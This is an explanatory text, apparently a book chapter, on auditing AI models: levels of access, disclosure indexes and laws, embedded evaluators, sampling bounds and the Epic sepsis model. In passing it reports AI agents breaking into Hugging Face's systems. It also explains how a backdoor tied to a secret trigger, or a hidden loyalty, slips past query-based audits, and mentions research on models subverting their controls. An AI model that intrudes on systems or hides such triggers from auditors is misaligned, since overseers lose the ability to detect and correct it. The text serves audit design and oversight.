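| Input features | Every input, including those the software adds itself | Can a protected characteristic, or a stand-in for one, affect the result? |
| Model type and size | The kind of model, the number of weights, any limit such as the depth of a tree | How much do the tested cases reveal about untested ones? |
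| Later training stages | Any training after the first round, and any model this one derives from | Which stage, or which company, introduced a fault? |
| Filters around the model | Standing instructions, web search, blocks on inputs or outputs | Does a result come from the model or from the software around it? |
| Version | An exact identifier, a date and a record of changes | Does the finding apply to the model in use today? |

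The row on later training matters most for language models. Developers first train them on general text and then train them further, for example on sample answers or on people's ratings of answers. Some companies start from another company's finished model, in which case the auditor has to ask that other company for most of the facts in the table.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 questions about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and an auditor can borrow many of them. One is what the five largest sources of each kind of data are, by volume. A vaguer question would let the developer reply "publicly available text". Another is whether customers get a quantized model, one whose weights the developer has rounded so that it needs less computing power to run. If they do, the developer's own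 test results may describe a slightly different model from the one the hospital bought.

### Four kinds of access

Auditors need documents for some entries in the inventory and access to the model itself for others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each kind of access permits. Many of these techniques are "attacks", or searches for inputs that make the model misbehave.

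| Access | What the auditor gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks developed on another model, automated searches that use only the outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights and internal computations, with permission to retrain | All of the above, plus attacks that use gradients, study of the model's internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
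| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Reviews of the data and methods, tests aimed at weak points that the documents reveal |

A gradient lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. For the credit score, the gradient is the three coefficients. For example, raising the share of the limit in use by a tenth adds 0.2 to the score. For a neural network, a computer can calculate the gradient from the weights and use it to find a harmful input far faster than by guessing. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, which can show whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally display.

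A little more access can help a lot. An auditor who knew the form of the bank's formula but saw only approvals and refusals needed about 20 answers to get rough trade-offs. If the bank also shows the score, which is grey-box access, the auditor can get the exact coefficients from four made-up applicants: one baseline and three who each differ from it in a single input.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor may run any analysis on the weights but can't copy them.

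Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds. An auditor who has every document and no way to query the model can't run a single test case, while one who has the weights may know nothing about the training data. Casper and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state what access the auditor had, since a clean result means less if the auditor could only submit questions. (Whether output tests can be enough for a particular audit question is a matter for the next section.)

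### Why documents alone are not enough

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. They conclude that an auditor should get at least black-box access to the trained model, and they argue that a copy of the training data isn't the most valuable thing to ask for if a developer will grant only one request.

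Their main reason is that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings. For example, two different pairs of weights fitted the bank's records about equally well, so an auditor who had all the records but not the finished formula couldn't tell which pair the bank used.

The training procedure has the same weakness, although it can reveal bad choices early. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. A whistleblower made this public in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the number five. But an auditor couldn't have learned from the number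 alone what ended up in people's feeds.

When the social network X disclosed what goes into its recommendation system and how the parts connect, outsiders learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. They still couldn't predict which posts a given user would see.

Cen and Alur give practical reasons for black-box access too. It exposes no code or data, the same test works on models of different types, and auditors can try cases that have not yet arisen. They also claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is too strong, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed that a company can give an auditor altered answers while its customers get the real ones. Cen and Alur list manipulation as a problem for future work.

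The comparison also treats each kind of access mostly on its own, but they are more useful in combination. In the income-cutoff example, the auditor would have learned little from either the model type or the eight answers alone, but together they determined all 200 decisions. So an auditor who already has query access should ask next for the model type and its limits. Disclosing that a model is "a decision tree at most four levels deep" reveals little of commercial value and can save thousands of queries.

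Cen and Alur agree that black-box access isn't always enough. It can't show what the developers intended, which matters in much of US law, or whether they followed good practice. But Cen and Alur doubt that auditors usually need the whole training pipeline, because nobody can design a separate audit for every system.

### How much developers disclose

The Transparency Index measures how much of this information is public. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed enough to answer each of the 100 questions about their flagship model. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The comparison is rough because the researchers made the questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged.

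Three groups of questions are directly relevant to the inventory. The data acquisition group has twelve questions about where the data came from. The data properties group has five, on size, languages, subject matter, outside access to the data, and whether someone else could rebuild the dataset. The model information group has four, including questions about the architecture and which other models this one derives from.

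| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% | 75% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
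| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 38% |

IBM raises these averages considerably. The other twelve companies average 25% on data acquisition and about 8% on data properties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models' weights, so outsiders can learn the architecture, but the only data property they disclose is dataset size. Six companies score no points for model information. This category includes basics such as model size and architecture, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index.

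None of the 13 adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports results on. An auditor should therefore treat every published test score as possibly inflated, since the model may have seen the questions during training.

The index awards points for disclosing information, whether or not it is true, so even IBM's perfect marks belong in the "stated but unchecked" column. The scores also describe models that their makers have since replaced. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still described the 2025 edition as current in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

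Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores, and after the companies replied with corrections and new disclosures, the average rose by almost ten points. An auditor who sends a written request with a deadline can therefore get facts that a search of the developer's website doesn't turn up. For six companies that had submitted no report, the researchers also had an AI agent search public documents. The agent answered an average of 13 questions per company with material that people had missed, but it added almost nothing on data, computing power and training methods. The researchers think this is because those answers require a close reading of a few long documents.

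### What the law gives to whom

If the developer won't answer voluntarily, what the auditor can find out depends partly on who commissioned the audit. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors hired by the developer from others, such as journalists, non-profits and regulators. A hired auditor can negotiate access in the contract, while a journalist has only what the developer publishes and what can be learned by using the product. Most disclosure laws give regulators more access than other auditors.

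| Law | Regulators | Auditors and business customers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation on request; power to evaluate the model | Shorter documentation for businesses that build on the model | Summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation and training data; source code under stricter conditions | Instructions for the organisation using the system | Entry in a register |
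| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Audit reports | Relevant data and premises, for the hired auditor | Audit reports, with confidential parts removed |
| California AB 2013 | Same as the public | Same as the public | Summary of the training datasets |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Same as the public | Hiring records that the employer supplies | Summary of the bias audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Reports of serious safety incidents | No specific right | The developer's approach to severe risks |

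The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation that covers most of the inventory, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the sources of the data and how the developer selected and filtered them. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. If it isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access through an API or to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which is one of the few ways an outside auditor can get a legal right to access a model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

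A business that builds one of these models into its own product gets a shorter set of documents, which should still include the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. If that business is the auditor's client, the auditor can ask it for them first, though it may have promised to keep them confidential. Developers that release a model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to produce either set unless the model poses a systemic risk.

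The public gets only a summary of the training content. The Commission's template requires large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. An auditor can use that list to check whether a medical forum was a major source, but not to find out which of its pages remained after filtering. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

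Credit scoring falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which give regulators much stronger rights, including access to the training data. Cen and Alur note that some high-risk systems need an assessment by an outside body while others need only the developer's own assessment, and credit scoring is in the second group. These rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that came into force that month had postponed them, until December 2027 for credit scoring.

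Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI, such as chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. It does not cover other models, such as a bank's credit formula. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the types of labels, any cleaning, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. These details would fill several rows of the inventory, but the law requires only a "high-level" summary, so a developer can satisfy much of it in a few general sentences. xAI sued to stop the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

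New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers severe risks from the largest developers' models. It will help an auditor learn how a company says it manages those risks, but it will do little to reveal the training data.

A law can also affect disclosure by setting who has to prove what. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit in the past year. It requires "statistically significant" results but doesn't specify whether the auditor should presume that the tool is fair. Cen and Alur point out that under a presumption of fairness, an employer does best to release as few records as possible, because the auditor then lacks the evidence to show bias. If the auditor had to presume bias until the records showed otherwise, the employer would have a strong incentive to supply them. A client can write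 the same rule into a purchase contract, so that any facts withheld count against the developer.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the largest AI companies offered outsiders more than any of these laws requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with what he called "employee-like access". The pledges came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that summer.

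More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full control over their reports and no payment that depends on what they find.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
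- Evaluators should disclose their methods and the limits of their access. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy or security.
- Companies should not retaliate, and funding should continue after unflattering findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

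The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and much less specific. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could do that and still give the auditor only black-box access.

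Apollo Research, one of the likely evaluators, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) the day after the accord. The paper proposes building each assessment around a safety claim that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or refute. This gives evaluators a clear task, but it also gives a developer a reason to refuse requests that aren't relevant to the agreed claim.

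The negotiations soon turned to publication. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole texts. CNBC reported that month that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

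On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

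The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It can also limit how much supporting evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

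Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. On the published terms, that conclusion is correct, because assessors who can speak only to approved employees do not have ordinary employee access.

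Another objection is about the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share board members and funders, and that some of their leaders used to work for the companies. His example is the head of Guidelight, who was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, but they are a good reason to apply the letter's first condition to the evaluators as strictly as to the companies, and to be wary when a company picks its own evaluators.

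Embedded evaluation has so far changed little for most outside auditors. A hospital might want to know whether a chatbot's training text covered rare diseases, but none of OpenAI's four pilots is designed to study that. The hospital can ask the developer for the same kind of access on a smaller scale, and point out that the developer has already granted it to someone else.

### The case for withholding

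Developers have real reasons for secrecy, and the auditor should record which of them applies to each withheld fact, because they justify different restrictions.

Developers most often withhold information to protect trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, and a rival that learned it could save years of experiments. Anthropic cites trade secrets as a reason for not publishing information about computing power and training, and adds that other details could help malicious actors. Stolen weights are an even greater security risk, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

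Privacy is a concern mainly for the data. The bank's records contain the financial histories of people who never agreed to let an auditor read them, and European data-protection law allows access only as far as it is necessary and proportionate.

Applicants can also game a published model. The applicant who scored 1.2 in the first section, with half the limit in use, could get a second card with the same limit. The share of the total limit in use would fall to a quarter and the score to 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7. The bank would then approve the loan, although the applicant owes as much as before. This is a good reason not to publish the weight on the share of the limit in use. It doesn't apply to missed payments, because applicants can only have fewer of those by paying on time.

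Wan and colleagues point to a legal reason for withholding training data, which companies mention less often. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, and a list of training sources would help the people suing them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The legal risk explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it, because the secrecy protects companies from claims that may be valid.

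IBM's full marks on data suggest that disclosure doesn't have to ruin a company. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may pay extra for documentation, so its example is weaker evidence about a company competing to build the most capable model.

These reasons count against full and immediate public disclosure, but they leave room to limit who sees the information, how detailed it is and when it is released. A rival can't copy a procedure shown only to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and an applicant can't game a formula that the bank shows only to the auditor. Counts by region, age and year answer many questions about coverage without identifying any borrower. Casper and colleagues propose supervised research rooms, legal penalties for leaks, and interfaces that let auditors analyse weights without copying them. A later section examines how well such arrangements work.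 Disclosure can also be staged, so that the auditor sees the full report immediately and the public sees the redacted parts once the secret has lost its value.

Limited disclosure, however, can leave out the evidence for an auditor's conclusion. A source who knew the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information the companies call intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. If a company redacts that information, readers have to take the auditor's word. The people whom a model affects may be told nothing at all. The prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS data would have gained little from an auditor's private copy of the formula unless the auditor could tell him whether the mistake had changed his score.

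## Testing the model through its answers alone

An auditor who gets none of the documents may still be able to submit cases to the model and record its answers. Those answers are enough to measure how often the model approves people from each group and how often it is wrong in cases with a known right answer, and to check whether an answer changes when the auditor alters one detail. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

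Researchers used this method to study human decisions before they applied it to machine learning models. Cen and Alur describe a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with made-up résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. The researchers could measure this difference without knowing how any employer made its decisions.

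### Measuring a gap

The auditor first decides which people the result should apply to and what to measure, such as the gap in approval rates between men and women among everyone who applied to the bank last year. Both choices should be in writing before the first query, because an auditor who calculates ten measures and then picks one can make almost any model look good or bad. Next, the auditor draws applicants at random from the bank's records and submits their files exactly as the bank would. Choosing applicants another way would gain little, because when a model could take any form, no other selection narrows the possibilities further.

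Say the model approves 535 of 1,000 men and 465 of 1,000 women. The measured gap is 7 points. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two approval rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people tested. This comes to about 4.4 points, so the interval runs from 2.6 to 11.4. If the auditor repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

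Greater precision requires much larger samples because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With approval rates near one half, a margin of one point takes about 19,200 people per group. The size of the smaller group also limits precision. With 1,000 men and 100 women, the margin is 10.3 points, and testing a million men instead would reduce it only to 9.8.

An interval doesn't always show whether the bank has broken a rule. If the contract allows a gap of at most 5 points, an interval from 2.6 to 11.4 is consistent with both compliance and a breach. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, so the verdict depends on the starting presumption. Given the same 2,000 answers, an auditor who presumes compliance would pass this bank, and one who presumes a breach would fail it. If the measured gap stayed at 7 points, the auditor would need about 4,800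 people per group for the interval to exclude 5.

Cen and Alur's framework covers requirements about the worst case as well as averages, for example that no reply in some set of conversations is more toxic than a given limit. A random sample can show that a model breaks such a rule but not that it keeps it, because an untested input might be the exception.

### When no failures turn up

Random queries can at best give an auditor an upper bound on how often rare failures happen. If a model fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent queries reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 queries, that chance is about 5%, so an auditor who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is $3/n$ when no failures appear, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 queries. A single failure among the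 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Whether such a bound is good enough depends on how much people use the model. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a day could fail a thousand times a day and still meet a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 answers.

The bound also assumes that the answers are independent. If an auditor writes 300 questions and rephrases each ten times, the 3,000 answers may contain little more information than 300 would, and the bound could be as high as 1%. The calculation also assumes that every failure is recognised. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the bad ones, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

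### Where the bounds stop holding

The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people ask in practice. If a chatbot never fails in English but fails on 1% of questions in Spanish, an auditor who asks 3,000 questions in English will find no failures and report a failure rate below 0.1%. But when a third of the real users write in Spanish, the actual rate is 0.33%. Casper and colleagues point out that how evaluators design their inputs always affects the result. Published test questions are a particularly poor substitute for real ones because the model may have been trained on them.

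A random sample can also miss a failure that has a very specific trigger. For example, a model might behave dangerously only when a message contains one particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so 30,000 messages that each contain a random one have a 0.03% chance of including it. The bound of 1 in 10,000 is still correct for ordinary users, who will almost never type the number by accident, but it does not apply to someone who knows the number and types it on purpose.

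The bound also applies only to the model that gave the answers. If a company sends a tenth of its customers' questions to a cheaper model, but none of the auditor's, the auditor knows nothing about that tenth, and the overall failure rate could be 10%. The sampling calculation can't detect a swapped model, though there are other tests for this.

### Not knowing where to look

Undisclosed training data makes this testing harder because the auditor can't tell which cases need extra queries. Suppose people over 85 make up 1% of a hospital's patients. A random sample of 3,000 patients would include about 30 of them. If the model fails for 5% of this group, the auditor has about a one in five chance of seeing none of those failures.

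An auditor who knew that the training data contained hardly anyone over 85 could test 300 patients in that age group and would almost certainly find the problem. Without that information, the auditor has no reason to choose people over 85 from among thousands of groups that might be poorly covered, such as patients on a rare drug or those whose records came from an older machine. The auditor can't test 300 people from every group.

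Casper and colleagues give other examples of facts that help an auditor decide what to test. If the people who supplied or rated the training examples were not representative, the auditor can test for the biases that group was likely to pass on. The developer's internal test results show what it has already checked, so the auditor can use the available queries to check other things.

Without knowing the training data or architecture, the auditor has to rely on general knowledge of the field to guess where the model is weak. A doctor can guess that a model trained on hospital records will do worse on conditions that hospitals seldom see, and some of these guesses will be right. But the auditor can't say how many other weak points went untested.

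### Audits from counts, records or a replica

Some auditors can't query the model and have to work with whatever data they can get. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with three levels of access. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend, using a public dataset of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance, using a public dataset of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York. They set aside 30% of each dataset for a full audit of the racial gap. They then degraded the audit data in various ways and checked how often the new estimates fell within the full audit's 95% interval.

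At the lowest level of access, the auditor receives only the number of true and false positives and negatives for each group. This can be enough for a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to examine the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

The company can protect privacy by adding random noise to the counts. A setting called ε, the privacy budget, controls the amount of noise, and in this simulation each count was off by 1/ε people on average. When ε was 1, every estimate from the full audit data fell within the interval. For a sample of 1,000, Zaccour and colleagues recommend keeping ε at 0.5 or above. The auditor can't use these counts to break the results down further, such as by age within each race, and has to trust the company to have counted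 correctly.

At the second level, the auditor has individual records and the model's answers, either because the company supplied both or because the auditor can query the model. At the third level, the auditor has records but no answers, so it trains a replica of the model and tests that. The table shows the share of estimates that fell within the full audit's interval, averaged over both datasets and over versions of each dataset with a small and a large racial gap.

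| Problem with the audit data | Records with the model's answers | Records and a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the records | 68% | 68% |
| Only 20% of the records | 55% | 55% |
| The least important input missing | 54% | 25% |
| 1% of values in the five main inputs missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| Computer-generated records instead of real ones | under 5% | under 5% |

An estimate outside the interval doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues think a serious misreading is highly unlikely if the records are complete and the sample is reasonably large. But small samples often showed a gap in the wrong direction. When Black people were truly at a 7-point disadvantage, this happened in 25% of samples of 500 and more than 10% of samples of 1,000.

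Those two figures are probably too pessimistic for an audit of one fixed model. The simulation retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data and resampled each audit set, which adds variation a real auditor wouldn't face. Sampling error alone would reverse the sign in only about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500.

The result on missing inputs matters most when the developer hasn't disclosed the architecture, because an auditor without a list of the model's inputs can't know whether any are missing. Incomplete records may produce different answers from those real people got. When the true gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller, so the auditor may mistake a biased model for a fair one. Using the company's original predictions avoids this problem, because they already reflect every input.

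Computer-generated records, which some companies offer to protect privacy, were worse than any other option. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that showed no racial gap, however large the real one was. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using such data for fairness audits.

The replica did as well as the original when both were tested on the same number of complete records. But the auditor has to use most of the records to train the replica. For the parole data, the auditor would need about 160% more records to get 90% of the estimates within the interval. The simulation also assumed that the auditor knew the model's type and training settings and had data much like the developer's. A developer that discloses neither its data nor its architecture withholds the information an auditor needs to build the replica.

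### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to US hospitals, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the bank's credit score does, and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

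Outside researchers tested the model by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the AUC was 0.63, while the vendor's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

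Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, according to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government health institute. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. With 2,552 cases, the margin of error on the 67% is less than two points, so chance can't explain these results.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers disagreed mostly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used different definitions. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team used criteria from US health agencies.

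The timing of the predictions also mattered. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 Michigan patients, in which the model looked accurate if the researchers included predictions made after a patient had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when doctors already suspected it. A score that rises when a doctor orders antibiotics also partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and the 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues names the use of antibiotics as an input as one possible reason for the first version's poor results.

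Epic released a second version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Epic also adopted the newer Sepsis-3 definition, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model (*Becker's Hospital Review's Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The 2026 study compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the second performed better at all four. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals.

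| Source of the figure | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's documentation and other vendor reports | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic's own tests at three sites | 2 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.85–0.94 |

The range in the last row comes entirely from the definition of sepsis. Using the same scores for the same patients, Dutta and colleagues got 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. An auditor who chose the definition after seeing the results could justify nearly any rating from good to excellent.

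The choice of patients matters as much. The second version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers had set the alert level so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

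A result from one hospital may not hold at another. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Those results are still relevant because more than 100 health care organisations were using that version in August 2025. The second version caught 60% of cases at a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. All four health systems had tuned the second version on their own records, so in effect each was testing a slightly different model.

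### Whether a model does harm, and why

The 2021 sepsis study did not examine how the model worked, but it showed that the model performed badly. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, argues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, that this is what an audit is for. She was replying to Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous audit needs more than output tests.

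Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its answers alone. They add that output tests can't separate the model from the filters around it and offer little help with repairs. O'Neil accepts the last two points but doesn't consider them flaws. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a job for the people who fix it. She adds that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix.

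O'Neil deals with the number of possible inputs by using historical records instead of inventing inputs. She gets all the records she can, which companies provide or regulators demand from them, and looks at how the system treated real people. This is a good answer, but it depends on having the company's records, whereas Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who can only submit queries. An outsider with only an ordinary user account can't use her method.

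For discrimination audits, O'Neil is mostly right. Approval rates are averages, so an auditor can measure them well with a large enough sample. Casper and colleagues object that a model can pass simple statistical tests and still be biased in its reasoning. A bank's model might approve men and women equally often overall because it favours women without children and penalises single mothers. O'Neil recommends running several tests, and one that compared single mothers with single fathers would reveal the bias against single mothers.

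If an auditor compares a model's answers for 100 single mothers and 100 single fathers, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so only a large gap would be clear. An auditor who makes 20 such comparisons at 95% confidence should also expect about one false alarm. A list of the model's inputs would help the auditor choose which comparisons to make. Where the legal question is intent, the auditor also needs to know the reason for a gap.

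Casper and colleagues are right about rare dangerous behaviour. Before a model's release, there are no records of how it treated people, and later records can show a rare harm only after it has happened. Queries don't fill this gap because they don't show how the model behaves on untested inputs. O'Neil's requirement that a model pass its tests consistently, with constant monitoring, works for frequent harms that a lender or hospital can still correct, but not for a chatbot that might help one user in a million carry out an attack. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that query-based audits of models with hidden loyalties found nothing unless the auditors knew whose interests the models served, whereas screening the training data found planted examples.

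Access to a model's internal computations can provide different evidence. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that may tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. An auditor limited to queries can only compare its answers across as many conversations as possible. An auditor who can also see the model's internal values can train a second program to predict the user's politics from them. If that program does no better than guessing, the chatbot probably isn't adapting to the user's politics, even in conversations the auditor never tried. A better program might have found the information, so this isn't proof. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to use them to analyse a large model thoroughly.

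## Inferring what the model was trained on

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot scores 90% on a medical exam but won't say whether the exam questions were in the training data. If they were, the chatbot may do much worse on questions from patients. Auditors may have other reasons to want to know what is in the data. A publisher may suspect that the developer used its books without permission. A hospital may want to know whether the developer has removed the records of patients who withdrew their consent, or whether the data included anyone over 85. If the developer won't answer, the auditor can try to infer the answer from how the model behaves.

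Methods for inferring a model's training data are better at showing that something was in the data than that it wasn't, so they suit the publisher better than the hospital.

### A score and a threshold

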